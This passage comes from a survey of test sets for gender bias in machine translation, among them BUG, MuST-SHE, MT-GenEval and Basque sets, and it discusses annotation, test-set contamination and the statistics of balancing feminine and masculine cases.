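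| Covid-19 research papers | 4,067 | 37 |
| All | 108,419 | 24 |

The sentences average 30.6 words, compared with 14.3 in WinoMT, and together they contain 110,544 different words, compared with 1,868. About 35 per cent of the sentences have more than one pronoun.

BUG also has stereotype labels like WinoMT's, based on census figures for each occupation. It contains 54,009 stereotypical sentences, 29,877 anti-stereotypical ones and 24,533 neutral ones.

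Automation reduces accuracy. Seventeen people checked about 1,700 sentences from BUG and found that the person's gender was labelled correctly in 85 per cent of them. Levy and colleagues examined 30 of the errors. In 20, the grammar fitted the pattern but the meaning did not, as in "A physician who respects her autonomy", where "her" refers to a patient. Another seven sentences were ambiguous. In one, a captain "ordered her crew to abandon ship", and "her" could mean the captain or the ship. The remaining three involved "his/her" or a pronoun inside a quotation.

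These errors could make a system look more biased than it is. BUG labels the physician as a woman, and so as anti-stereotypical. A system that translates the word as masculine has missed no evidence about the physician's gender, but it loses a point in the anti-stereotypical group, just as a biased system would. If a sentence about a nurse contains the same kind of error, a system that follows the stereotype gains a point.

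Levy and colleagues translated BUG into eight languages with three publicly available models and scored the translations with WinoMT's software. The figures below are averages over the eight languages.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 71.0 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| mBART50 | 71.0 | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| M2M-100 (small version) | 67.8 | 48.4 | 17.5 |

Both gaps were positive for every model in every language, so the models did better on men and on stereotypical roles in real text too. The label errors may explain part of the gaps, but probably not all of them, because the gaps are so large and consistent. The stereotype gap also grew with the number of pronouns in a sentence. M2M-100's accuracy is only about three points below that of the other models, although its gender gap is far wider. Three quarters of the sentences have masculine pronouns, so a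 model can do badly on women without losing much overall accuracy.

For pronoun resolution, they tested SpanBERT on the human-checked sentences. It linked the pronoun to the right person 65.1 per cent of the time, with a gender gap of 10.2 points and a stereotype gap of 6.0. They then trained it further on BUG's anti-stereotypical sentences. The gaps fell to 5.8 and 2.9, and accuracy dropped by one point. The test sentences were not in the extra training data, but they came from the same 14 patterns. As with WinoMT, some of the improvement may therefore be limited to those patterns.

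### Sentences from biographies

Wikipedia biographies are a convenient source because each article is mostly about one person and often exists in several languages. *GeBioToolkit* (Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet, 2019) used them to make GeBioCorpus. The software took articles on living people in English, Spanish and Catalan, inferred each person's gender from whether "he" or "she" was more common in the article, and matched sentences that seemed to have the same meaning. People who checked 50 of the matches judged 87.5 per cent correct on average. Native or fluent speakers then corrected 2,000 sentences, half about women and half about men.

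Counting sentences by the gender of their subject does not ensure that they test for gender bias. One sentence in GeBioCorpus praises the colloquial language of a man's poetry. The Spanish version begins *Su poesía*, and *su* can mean "his" or "her", so the Spanish translation would be the same if the poet were a woman.

*OCCGEN* (Costa-jussà, Basta and colleagues, 2022) went further and balanced the genders within each occupation, so that female politicians are matched with male politicians and not with male athletes. The process started with 15,421 people in 644 occupations who had articles in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, and left only 524 sentences about 286 people in 59 occupations. A second set, in English and Swahili, has 730 sentences. When people judged the translations from English into Arabic, the systems were right 41 per cent of the time for women and 78 per cent for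 men. The difference was smaller in Spanish, at 62 and 71 per cent.

### What a search leaves out

A search can return only the constructions that its designer thought of. Bentivogli and colleagues reduced this problem by reading 2,500 sentence pairs before writing any patterns, but a construction that occurs once in 10,000 sentences would probably not have appeared in that sample. BUG's patterns are narrower. They derive from constructed sentences, and each requires a listed occupation and a pronoun. BUG therefore addresses the criticism that constructed sentences sound artificial, but not the criticism that they deal mostly with occupations.

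Each source also has its own speakers and style. TED speakers prepare their talks and often talk about themselves, so the talks are a good source of ambiguous cases such as "I was born". An encyclopedia hardly ever uses "I" outside quotations. It also covers people its editors consider notable. Studies cited by Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet found that only 13 to 23 per cent of Wikipedia biographies were about women, depending on the language and year. Biographies of men dealt more with sport, and those of women more with divorce. Even in GeBioCorpus, which has equal numbers of sentences about women and men, the two halves differ in how often they cover sport, religion and the armed forces. None of these sources is much like a text message or a letter from a doctor, which people also translate by machine.

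Another drawback of MuST-SHE is that it lacks stereotype labels. BUG shows that census figures can supply such labels with little effort, but this method works only for occupations. Many of MuST-SHE's gender-marked words, such as the word for "born" in a sentence about being born in Mumbai, are not associated with a gender stereotype.

### Test sentences in the training data

Natural test sentences were usually public before anyone put them in a test set. A language model may therefore have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. If so, a good score may reflect memorization instead of skill.

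Test sets built from TED talks are clearly at risk of containing text that a model has already seen in training. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *From Unaligned to Aligned*, gathered talk transcripts and their translations in 113 languages to train language models, and earlier collections from 2018 and 2020 served the same purpose. Bentivogli and colleagues removed the MuST-SHE segments from MuST-C before they trained their own systems on it. Researchers who test someone else's model cannot do this, and often don't know what the model was trained on.

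Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much contamination affects translation scores. They searched their training data, which came from public sources, and found about 10 per cent of their test examples in it. They removed these, then deliberately added test examples to the training data of some models and compared them with models trained without any. Training on original sentences paired with their translations raised the BLEU score of an eight-billion-parameter model by up to 30 points, compared with about 9 for a one-billion-parameter model. Training on only the originals or only the translations had small, inconsistent effects. The large gains did not carry over to a newer, unseen test set, so the models had mostly memorised the answers.

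A model that has learned a translation from one language may also reproduce it from another. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on the translation test set FLORES-200. On that set, Bloomz scored 40 to 90 BLEU into several languages, but on other texts it scored close to zero from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. Rewording the source often failed to stop Bloomz from reproducing the translations it had learned. It still scored above 60 BLEU into Tamil when Tan and colleagues replaced the English, French or Spanish original with a new version translated from Portuguese.

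Tan and colleagues suggest detecting memorised text by changing the names of people and places, which lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points. But Llama, which they used as an uncontaminated comparison, also lost about 10 points, which weakens the evidence for this method. Some loss is unavoidable when the reference translation still contains the old names.

The effect can be much smaller in speech recognition. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found that large parts of two standard speech test sets appear in public training data. Training a recogniser's language model on test transcripts changed the number of errors only slightly, although the recogniser gave much higher probabilities to the transcripts the model had seen.

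All of these experiments used general test sets and none measured gender accuracy, but contamination could still affect it. A model that has memorised *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* will produce the right feminine forms even if it would use masculine forms for an unfamiliar speaker. MuST-SHE's ambiguous cases may help detect this. If a text-only system is unusually accurate on them for both women and men, it may have memorised them, though the topic of a sentence could also hint at the speaker's gender.

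Edited and generated sentences are less likely to be in a model's training data at first, because they do not exist until someone makes the test. Robinson and colleagues chose generated biographies partly because models might already have been trained on the Wikipedia ones. They also marked their files with canaries, distinctive strings that developers can search for to keep a test set out of training data.

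This protection can end once the test set is public. *Tower* (2024), which introduced a family of translation models, lists MT-GenEval among the data used to train them to follow instructions. The list does not specify whether the data came from the development portion, which Currey and colleagues released for improving models, or the test portion. Constructed sets such as WinoMT have been online for years and face the same risk. For natural data, the safest source may be talks given after a model's training ended, but compilers would have to repeat the manual checks and annotation each time they updated the set.

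## Variety of gender phenomena

Bentivogli and colleagues asked for a "diversified assortment" of gender phenomena but did not list the ways cases should differ. Their data and later test sets suggest at least six. In a sentence from MuST-SHE that illustrates all six, a male speaker says of a woman, "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends, these older women". The Italian translation is *Tornava per incontrare un paio delle sue più care amiche, queste signore anziane*.

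| What varies | Range of cases | In this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cue | A pronoun, a noun such as "mother", a name, or no cue at all | The noun "women" |
| Part of speech | Article, pronoun, noun, verb or adjective | An article (in *delle*), a noun (*amiche*) and four adjectives (*sue*, *care*, *queste*, *anziane*) |
| Single word or agreement chain | One gender-marked word, or several that must match | Two phrases with matching words |
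| Number of people | One or more, of the same or different genders | The woman and her two friends |
| Distance from cue to word | From the next word to an earlier sentence | "Women" comes three words after "friends" |
| Language pair | Few or many gender-marked words | Six in Italian, three in French |

The pronouns in this sentence don't indicate the friends' gender, because "she" and "her" refer to someone else. Italian *sue* (her) agrees in gender with the friends and would be the same if they were a man's friends. To choose *amiche* over the masculine *amici*, a system has to rely on the word "women" later in the sentence. The second phrase is easier because *queste* and *anziane* only have to agree with *signore*, the word for "women". The masculine *dei suoi più cari amici* would still be grammatical Italian, whereas *questi signore anziani* is ungrammatical.

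The French version has *deux de ses amies les plus chères, ces femmes plus âgées*. Only *amies*, *chères* and *âgées* count as gender-marked words, because *ses* and *ces* are the same for both genders. German would mark only the noun, *Freundinnen*.

### Parts of speech

MuST-SHE originally had no labels for most of these differences, so researchers could not tell from a score which kinds of word caused errors. *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) added two layers of annotation. The first gives the part of speech of every gender-marked word and divides adjectives into descriptive ones, such as "glad", and limiting ones, such as "my" and "this". The second marks agreement chains, which are groups of gender-marked words that belong to one phrase and so should have the same gender.

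Six master's students in linguistics and translation, two for each language, independently annotated the whole set for their language. Their agreement on parts of speech was between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. For agreement chains, the two annotations overlapped by 89 to 94 per cent.

| Annotated items | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 487 | 325 | 413 |
| Pronouns | 104 | 61 | 48 |
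| Limiting adjectives | 118 | 106 | 149 |
| Descriptive adjectives | 676 | 576 | 448 |
| Nouns | 607 | 344 | 346 |
| Verbs | 107 | 494 | 622 |
| All gender-marked words | 2,099 | 1,906 | 2,026 |
| Agreement chains | 420 | 293 | 421 |

The phenomena vary widely by language pair, with nearly six times as many gender-marked verbs in Italian as in Spanish. Nouns make up about a fifth of the gender-marked words in the three languages combined, and roughly 70 per cent of those nouns are occupations. Occupations therefore account for only about 15 per cent of the gender-marked words in these talks.

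Savoldi and colleagues then tested three models that translate English speech directly into text. The large model was trained on about 1.25 million examples, and the two small ones on 250,000 to 275,000 examples from MuST-C. The large model and one of the small ones split text into frequent groups of letters, a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE). The other small model splits text into single characters, which earlier research had linked to better handling of word endings.

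Gender accuracy is the share of words in the correct gender among the annotated words that a system produces in either gender. It averaged 53.1 per cent for feminine words and 81.3 per cent for masculine ones across the models and languages. The large model had by far the best BLEU scores, but on feminine words it was no better than the character model in Spanish or French, and five points worse in Italian.

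The breakdown by part of speech compares only the two small models, which were trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage accuracy for feminine words, then for masculine words.

| Language and model | Verbs | Nouns | Descriptive adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BPE | 44.4 / 93.8 | 21.1 / 89.0 | 57.4 / 80.0 |
| Spanish, character | 60.0 / 84.2 | 37.4 / 89.7 | 61.2 / 79.7 |
| French, BPE | 51.3 / 79.8 | 16.4 / 93.5 | 50.6 / 78.6 |
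| French, character | 68.4 / 75.0 | 27.4 / 95.3 | 63.0 / 81.4 |
| Italian, BPE | 63.7 / 83.7 | 28.6 / 92.2 | 62.0 / 76.7 |
| Italian, character | 66.7 / 89.2 | 33.3 / 94.3 | 70.6 / 84.5 |

Nouns were by far the worst category. Both models used the masculine for most feminine nouns in every language, and accuracy was 52 to 77 percentage points lower for feminine nouns than for masculine ones. The gap was generally smaller for articles, where accuracy was 47 to 54 per cent for feminine forms and 68 to 77 per cent for masculine ones.

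Savoldi and colleagues suspect that nouns for occupations are responsible, because systems associate many jobs with men even in naturally occurring sentences. Word frequency does not seem to be the main reason, because feminine nouns were not consistently the rarest group in the test set, and other parts of speech had a lower ratio of feminine to masculine forms in the training data.

### What a test of occupations would have missed

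A test confined to occupations would have found the most severe bias in these models but would have been a poor guide to how they handle other words. In French, the small BPE model was right for 16.4 per cent of feminine nouns but for 50.3 per cent of all feminine words. The first figure alone would greatly overstate the model's errors in a translated talk.

The test would also have missed errors in verbs and adjectives, which are less frequent but still mostly affect women. Savoldi and colleagues point out that extra training on constructed sentences about occupations may reduce stereotyping without producing more feminine forms in other kinds of words, and a test of occupations would not detect this limitation.

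The annotators examined more than 5,000 gender-marked words that were missing from the small models' output, and found that the models had often used wording that doesn't mark gender. For "I felt really good", the French reference has *je me suis senti*, with a participle that marks gender. One model wrote *je me sentais*, a different past tense that is the same for women and men. Such changes are easy with verbs but much harder with nouns and adjectives, and the models seldom made them with nouns. Partly because of these changes, the models produced as few as 32 per cent of the annotated verbs in either gender, so the verb scores depend on relatively few words.

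### Agreement within a phrase

An agreement chain can be a noun with its article and adjectives, as in Italian *delle sue più care amiche*. It can also be a compound verb, such as Italian *è stata attratta* (she was attracted), or a linking verb with the words that complete it, such as French *devenu un professeur* (became a teacher). Agreement is looser with linking verbs, so *Elle est devenue un canard* (she became a duck) is correct French even though *canard* is masculine.

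The small models almost never mixed genders within a chain. Between 0 and 2.5 per cent of the feminine chains that they produced were mixed, or one or two cases at most. Nearly all the errors were consistently masculine chains. In Spanish, the BPE model made 64.4 per cent of feminine chains masculine throughout, but made 3.6 per cent of masculine chains feminine.

These figures cover only the 30 to 50 per cent of chains that the models reproduced in full, so the annotators checked about 1,200 others by hand and found three with mixed genders. They also checked 150 sentences in which a verb or adjective has to agree with a more distant subject, and found four failures. One sentence was about a nurse taking premature babies from their incubators, "desperate to get them to safety". The Spanish output made "desperate" masculine and plural, to match the incubators.

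Grammatical agreement is thus a separate skill from choosing the right gender, and these models mostly got agreement right. Because of this, a system that writes *dei suoi più cari amici* for the women in the TED sentence has probably made only one wrong choice, but a count by word records four errors. MuST-SHE's 2,026 Italian words therefore provide fewer than 2,026 independent tests.

### Several people in one sentence

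MuST-SHE labels each item with a single category, although natural sentences often mention several people. For *gENder-IT*, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) split part of MuST-SHE's English–Italian data into 694 single sentences and tagged the nouns and pronouns that refer to people, leaving out nouns such as "dad" that already specify gender. Each tag is based only on information in the sentence. Of the 950 tags, 138 are feminine, 190 masculine and 622 ambiguous.

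Numbers distinguish the people of ambiguous gender in a sentence, because a single label per sentence could not represent every combination of their genders. In one sentence, a doctor remembers "another nurse", who was not the one looking after a Mrs Drucker. Italian has *infermiera* for a female nurse and *infermiere* for a male one, so the two nurses alone allow four correct translations.

Gender ambiguity in English does not always affect the Italian translation. "Why did I send her home?" needs only one translation, because nothing in the Italian shows the speaker's gender. "Do you remember that patient" needs two, with *quel paziente* for a man and *quella paziente* for a woman. Vanmassenhove and Monti provided alternative translations for 148 of the 694 sentences in their set. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the first 50 sentences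 of the set for a manual analysis of errors in GPT translations.

ConGA, the 2026 annotation guidelines, builds on this set. Rescigno and colleagues tagged the English again, with 1,559 tags, and also tagged the Italian output of two models. In Italian, they tagged only words that visibly mark gender. For example, if "we" refers to women, *reattive* (reactive) gets a feminine tag, but *sensibili* (sensitive) gets none because that form is the same for men and women. Each person has a number that links their English and Italian tags, so a program can track them across the translation.

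The earlier counts of masculine and feminine forms come from this annotation. It also shows how often the models chose the right gender for references whose gender the English revealed and the Italian marked. The language model TowerLLM was right for all of the men and 93 per cent of the women, while the older translation model mBART was right for 99 per cent of the men and 78 per cent of the women.

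The scores that Rescigno and colleagues emphasise look much worse. TowerLLM reproduced only 35.4 per cent of feminine references and 48.6 per cent of masculine ones. But these percentages count every tagged English word, including many pronouns that Italian leaves out, so they are not error rates.

Following each person also revealed an inconsistency that the study of agreement chains could not, in which each phrase is grammatical but the person's gender changes between clauses. One English sentence is about women who had to leave work when they married because their husbands wouldn't let them work. Both models translated "married" as the feminine *sposate* and then "them" as the masculine *li*. In another sentence, TowerLLM addressed the same person as *asciutta* (dry, feminine) and *bravo* (good, masculine).

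One linguist annotated the data, and neither model is among the strongest now available. The comparison also does not show that language models in general are better at following cues. Manna and colleagues tested models on constructed pairs of sentences with opposite cues and gave credit only when a model got both right. The older translation models did as well as or better than the newer language models.

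### A cue in an earlier sentence

When Vanmassenhove and Monti split the talks into single sentences, they sometimes separated a person from the only cue to their gender. MT-GenEval's contextual subset tests such cases. In one item, a man "wriggles free" of an attacker. The next sentence begins "The librarian is then run over by a car", and only the earlier "he" shows that the Spanish should be *el bibliotecario* rather than *la bibliotecaria*.

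Currey and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention a profession but contain no gendered words or common first names. Annotators kept those that mention exactly one person and whose gender is clear from at least one of the two preceding sentences. The subset has 1,100 of these, in fixed numbers:

| Stereotype of the profession | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 150 | 150 |
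| Masculine | 150 | 150 |
| Neutral | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 550 | 550 |

In 2022, professional translators judged how three commercial systems translated 600 of these sentences into eight languages. The systems' accuracy ranged from 50.5 per cent in Arabic to 61.3 per cent in Hindi. A system that always chose the masculine would get 50 per cent. The translators judged the human reference translations correct 91 to 98 per cent of the time, so the task was possible. However, they often disagreed about the references in French, Hindi and Russian.

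Systems trained to use context do better, but the improvement varies by gender and stereotype. In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) trained models for German and French with and without access to the preceding sentence, then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct translation or to a copy with the opposite gender. Context raised overall accuracy from 54 to 69 per cent in German and from 53 to 69 per cent in French.

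| Person and stereotype of the profession | German, without → with context (%) | French, without → with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, feminine | 17.3 → 56.0 | 21.3 → 49.3 |
| Woman, masculine | 18.0 → 40.0 | 8.7 → 30.9 |
| Man, feminine | 88.7 → 89.3 | 87.3 → 96.7 |
| Man, masculine | 97.3 → 93.3 | 97.3 → 97.3 |

Nearly all the improvement was for women, and it was larger when the job fitted the stereotype. In German, context opened a 16-point gap between women in stereotypical jobs and women in other jobs, up from almost zero, which the overall score would not have shown.

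Context can also reduce accuracy when it contains no gender cue. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested Basque parliamentary sentences whose preceding sentence does not reveal anyone's gender. Adding the preceding sentence as context reduced accuracy on feminine cases in Spanish from 10 to 2 per cent. When they replaced it with a sentence from a TED talk, accuracy was 12 per cent. They suggest that the parliamentary subject matter pushed the model towards masculine forms.

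More recently, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, used the contextual subset to test Gemma-3-27B, a general language model. Its average score over the eight languages was 47.0 per cent when given only the sentence and 67.5 per cent when also given the context. An explicit instruction about the person's gender raised the score to 72.9 per cent. When the model generated its own instruction from the context, the score was only 60.7 per cent.

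These scores are not comparable with those from 2022 because Merx and colleagues used an automatic measure that requires at least one word in the correct gender. That measure also counts some irrelevant words as errors, so the true accuracy may be higher. Even so, the model made good use of an earlier cue, but did worse than when it received the answer directly.

### Basque, a source language without grammatical gender

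All the sets above start from English, where "he" and "she" are the most common gender cues. Basque has one pronoun for both, so a Basque test cannot reuse the English design unchanged. Murillo and colleagues made two sets that approach this problem from opposite directions.

The first is WinoMTeus, a Basque version of WinoMT and the source of the results for 15 systems described earlier. Murillo and colleagues made a glossary of 78 occupations, translated the sentences with GPT-4o and corrected them by hand. They also changed details such as currencies and emergency numbers to suit the Basque Country. Many sentences became identical because the translation lost the distinction between "he" and "she", and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences.

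Murillo and colleagues compared the share of feminine translations for each occupation with local employment figures. For Spanish, the correlation was highest for GPT-5, at 0.49, and almost zero for the smallest Llama model, at 0.07. The better systems partly reflected which jobs women do, but they still used the masculine too often. Tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers are each at least 86 per cent women in the Basque figures, but the systems usually translated them as masculine. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as mostly feminine.

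The second set, FLORES+Gender, uses real text from news, travel and children's reference articles, and tests translation into Basque. It has 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. The difference usually doesn't show in Basque, so the test checks whether the quality of the whole translation changes with the gender of the people in the original. Labels show whether a sentence mentions several people, contains a name or, in Spanish, uses the masculine for people in general.

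Most differences in quality were small, and the few significant ones did not all favour the same gender. The clearest pattern was that three systems did better on sentences with the general masculine, such as one about *los parisinos* (Parisians), than on the versions with feminine forms. This may reflect how unusual *las parisinas* is as a term for all Parisians as much as the treatment of women.

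The evidence for the other labels is weak. Murillo and colleagues made 150 comparisons across systems, labels and quality measures, and marked 17 as significant. About 15 would be significant by chance alone at the loosest threshold they used.

### How many cases each phenomenon needs

The Basque results illustrate the main objection to variety. Covering more phenomena in a test set of a given size leaves fewer cases of each, and a researcher who compares many small groups will find some differences by chance.

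MuST-SHE also has too few examples in some categories to compare models reliably. On feminine pronouns in Italian, the BPE model scored 75.0 per cent and the character model 52.9 per cent, although the character model usually scores higher. The Italian set has only 48 pronouns across both genders, so a few words could account for the difference. Savoldi and colleagues call results for such fine divisions "particularly unstable".

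One approach is to choose a few categories in advance and set a minimum number of cases for each, as MT-GenEval's contextual subset does. With 150 sentences in a group, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is small enough to detect the 16-point gap between the two groups of women in German. But Currey and colleagues obtained these numbers by using only sentences that mention one person and a profession, so the subset offers little evidence about sentences with several people or about verbs with no profession mentioned nearby.

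A minimum of 150 feminine and 150 masculine words for each part of speech would be hard to meet with natural data. If the genders are about equal within each category, MuST-SHE meets it for four of the six parts of speech in French and Italian, and for three in Spanish. Systems also fail to produce many of the annotated words, which reduces the usable number further. Compilers could search for more sentences with the scarce parts of speech, although Spanish grammar limits how many gender-marked verbs they would find. Otherwise they can merge the small categories, as Savoldi and colleagues did when they grouped articles, pronouns and limiting adjectives as function words.

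## Why equal numbers of feminine and masculine cases

The 2020 specification calls for equal and sufficient numbers of feminine and masculine cases. Test set compilers can also balance other properties of the items, and each kind of balance rules out a different way for a system to score well without translating gender well.

### What can be balanced

Bentivogli and colleagues balanced MuST-SHE by the gender of the forms that the translation needs, by category and by the gender of the speaker. The first release had these numbers of items:

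| | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine | French, feminine | French, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (Category 1) | 278 | 282 | 316 | 296 |
| Unambiguous (Category 2) | 238 | 264 | 226 | 236 |
| Total | 516 | 546 | 542 | 532 |

The numbers of feminine and masculine cases have to be about equal within each category as well as overall. If most of the feminine cases were ambiguous and most of the masculine ones unambiguous, a system would do worse on the feminine cases simply because they had fewer cues.

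Words are less evenly divided than items. Savoldi (2023), in *Gender Bias in Automatic Translation*, counts 898 feminine and 1,044 masculine words in the Italian part of a later release. A system that always used the masculine would be right for 54 per cent of the words but only 51 per cent of the items. The speakers are almost evenly divided, with 143 whose TED profiles use "she" and 144 whose profiles use "he". The TED translators had used masculine forms for one other speaker, who uses "they", so Savoldi left out the sentences in which this speaker refers to themselves and kept those about other people.

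The last property is whether the speaker and the referent have the same gender. They always do in ambiguous cases, but in only about half of the unambiguous ones. In one unambiguous case where they differ, a woman calls Dean Kamen "one of the great DIY innovators", and the Italian translation must use the masculine *uno dei più grandi innovatori*.

If people in the test set usually talked about others of their own gender, a system that knew the speaker's gender from the voice or a label could get most unambiguous cases right without using cues such as "his". When the genders match only half the time, this method is no better than guessing. Here is how two simple rules would do on the Italian items:

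| Rule | Ambiguous cases (%) | Unambiguous cases (%) | All cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the masculine | 50 | 53 | 51 |
| Always use the speaker's gender | 100 | about 50 | about 76 |

In one experiment, Bentivogli and colleagues gave a translation system a label for the speaker's gender. In ambiguous Italian cases, the label raised the share of feminine words translated correctly from 15.9 to 43.0 per cent. In unambiguous cases, the share fell from 48.9 to 46.9 per cent, which they attribute to the items where speaker and referent differ. The small drop shows that this system was mostly not copying the label, which the researchers could not have known without those items.

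Balance can also conflict with variety. Savoldi describes two other kinds of case in the TED talks. The translation of "Camilla and I have now been to other organizations" depends on the gender of both the speaker and Camilla, and "There was one black professor" contains no cue to the professor's gender. Across three languages, the compilers found only 28 cases like the first and 103 like the second. Many of the 103 were masculine because translators use the masculine for people in general. There were too few feminine cases to match them. The release includes these 131 items, but Savoldi did not use them in her experiments.

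### How imbalance can reverse a ranking

Suppose 70 per cent of the cases in a test set are masculine. One system always uses the masculine, and another is right 65 per cent of the time for each gender.

| System | 70% masculine set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 70% | 50% |
| Right 65% of the time for each gender | 65% | 65% |

The first system wins on the unbalanced set although it is wrong about every woman. In general, overall accuracy is

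*p* × *A*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *A*<sub>f</sub>

where *p* is the masculine share of the cases, and *A*<sub>m</sub> and *A*<sub>f</sub> are the system's accuracy on masculine and feminine cases. As *p* rises, errors on women have less effect on the total.

A masculine share of 70 per cent is realistic. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues report in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) that speakers whose pronoun is "he" account for 71 per cent of the segments in MuST-C's English–Italian data.

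Few systems use the masculine every time, but two of the models that Manna and colleagues tested chose it about 85 per cent of the time when they had no gender cue. A system that used the masculine at that rate regardless of the person's gender would score 64 per cent on the unbalanced set and 50 per cent on the balanced one.

Gaido and colleagues tested several systems on MuST-SHE's ambiguous cases, including a text translation model with no information about the speaker and a speech translation model that received a gender label. Two of the systems would change order if the set were unbalanced. The last column below recalculates the Italian results for a set that is 70 per cent masculine.

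| System | Feminine (%) | Masculine (%) | Overall, MuST-SHE (%) | Overall, 70% masculine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, no label | 16.2 | 88.5 | 51.5 | 66.8 |
| Speech model, with label | 68.8 | 60.6 | 64.9 | 63.1 |

The labelled model leads by 13 points on MuST-SHE but would trail by nearly 4 on the unbalanced set. In French, the models' order would change only if more than about 73 per cent of the cases were masculine.

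Imbalance can also affect which version of a model developers keep, since they choose it using a validation set, which is separate from the test set. MuST-C's standard validation set has the same imbalance as its training data, so Gaido and colleagues made a balanced one from 20 talks to avoid favoring biased models.

### Reporting each gender separately

Balance is arguably unnecessary if researchers report accuracy for each gender. The always-masculine system would get 100 per cent for men and 0 for women on either set, so it would not be mistaken for the better system. Researchers can also average the two accuracies into a single figure, which is 50 per cent for the always-masculine system and 65 for the other, however many cases of each gender there are.

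This objection is largely right, and it is a good reason to publish both accuracies even for a balanced set. But some scores for each gender depend on the ratio of masculine to feminine cases. WinoMT's gender gap, for instance, compares F1 scores. A system's F1 score for women falls whenever it gives a man a feminine form, and a set with more men has more chances for this error.

An unequal split can produce a large gender gap by itself. If a system is right 71 per cent of the time for both genders and all its mistakes are switches to the other gender, its gap would be zero on a balanced set but about 25 points in favour of men on BUG, where 76 per cent of the sentences have masculine pronouns. Two of the three models that Levy and colleagues tested on BUG had 71 per cent accuracy, with average gaps of 24.2 and 29.3. The imbalance probably explains less than 25 points of these gaps, because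 some mistakes produce no clear gender, but the gaps are still hard to interpret without separate accuracies for each gender. The third model's gap of 48.4 is too wide for the imbalance alone to explain.

The other advantage of balance is precision. The variance of the difference between the two accuracies is

*A*<sub>f</sub>(1 − *A*<sub>f</sub>)/*n*<sub>f</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>(1 − *A*<sub>m</sub>)/*n*<sub>m</sub>

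where *n*<sub>f</sub> and *n*<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of feminine and masculine cases. If the accuracies are similar, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/*n*<sub>f</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>m</sub>. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the numbers are equal. The margins below are 95 per cent margins for accuracies near 50 per cent, and they assume that the cases are independent.

| Feminine cases | Masculine cases | Total | Margin of error for the difference (points) |
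|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | ±6.2 |
| 300 | 700 | 1,000 | ±6.8 |
| 300 | 300 | 600 | ±8.0 |
| 700 | 700 | 1,400 | ±5.2 |

With 1,000 cases, the uneven split makes the margin of error about 9 per cent wider than the even split does. A researcher who reports both accuracies may reasonably accept this modest loss of precision.

An equal split does not always give the most precise measure of the gap between masculine and feminine accuracy. If a system is right about 90 per cent of the time for men and 50 per cent for women, the feminine result is less certain, and the best split of 1,000 cases would be about 625 feminine and 375 masculine. But that split would narrow the margin of error by only about 3 per cent, and compilers do not know in advance how future systems will perform.

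### Finding feminine cases or discarding masculine ones

A compiler with 300 feminine and 700 masculine cases can balance them by discarding 400 masculine ones. This makes the overall score easier to interpret, but it widens the margin of error in the comparison between women and men from 6.8 to 8.0 points. Finding 400 more feminine cases would instead reduce the margin to 5.2 points.

Balancing feminine and masculine cases can leave a test set small, as it did with the German extension of 2023. Savoldi and colleagues searched MuST-C's development and test data, along with other TED talks, for English sentences whose German translations needed gender-marked words. Two applied linguistics students each checked and annotated half of the data, then revised the other's work. The search had returned more masculine than feminine cases, so the researchers dropped the surplus masculine ones.

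| | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 23 | 23 |
| Unambiguous | 77 | 77 |

With 23 ambiguous cases for each gender, one sentence can change the accuracy for that gender by more than four points. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, the margin of error for the difference between genders is about 29 points, so these cases can reveal only a very large gap. The observed gap was very large. For the unambiguous cases, the margin is about 16 points.

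Suppose the search had found 54 masculine ambiguous cases to go with the 23 feminine ones, matching men's 70 per cent share of speakers in MuST-C. Keeping all 77 sentences would have reduced the margin of error from 29 to 24 points. Adding ten cases of each gender to the balanced set would have achieved the same reduction with only 66 sentences. Any extra search time is therefore better spent on finding feminine cases.

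MuST-SHE's original compilers gathered more than 250 additional talks because the 40 or so outside MuST-C's training portion did not provide enough cases. Their search patterns were specific to each gender, so a compiler short of feminine cases could run only the feminine patterns on new material.

Because Currey and colleagues' set includes rewritten sentences, it avoids the shortage and is exactly balanced without discarding anything, but half of it is no longer naturally occurring language.

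When compilers can't find more feminine cases, they can publish the full set along with a balanced subset, as Levy and colleagues did with BUG. The subset has 12,922 sentences for each gender and is also balanced between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. Sun and colleagues give an example that shows why balancing the roles is useful. Suppose a model correctly links "secretary" to women 60 per cent of the time and to men 20 per cent, and correctly links "doctor" to women 20 per cent of the time and to men 60 per cent. Its average accuracy is the same for both genders, even though it follows stereotypes for both jobs.

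Each requirement reduces the number of usable sentences. Balancing BUG by gender alone could have kept 52,298 of its 108,419 sentences, but the balanced subset has 25,844. This loss is acceptable in a set this large because the margin of error for the difference between genders is still only about 1.2 points. A proportional loss would make the margin too wide in a set of a few hundred sentences.

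### Balance and real usage

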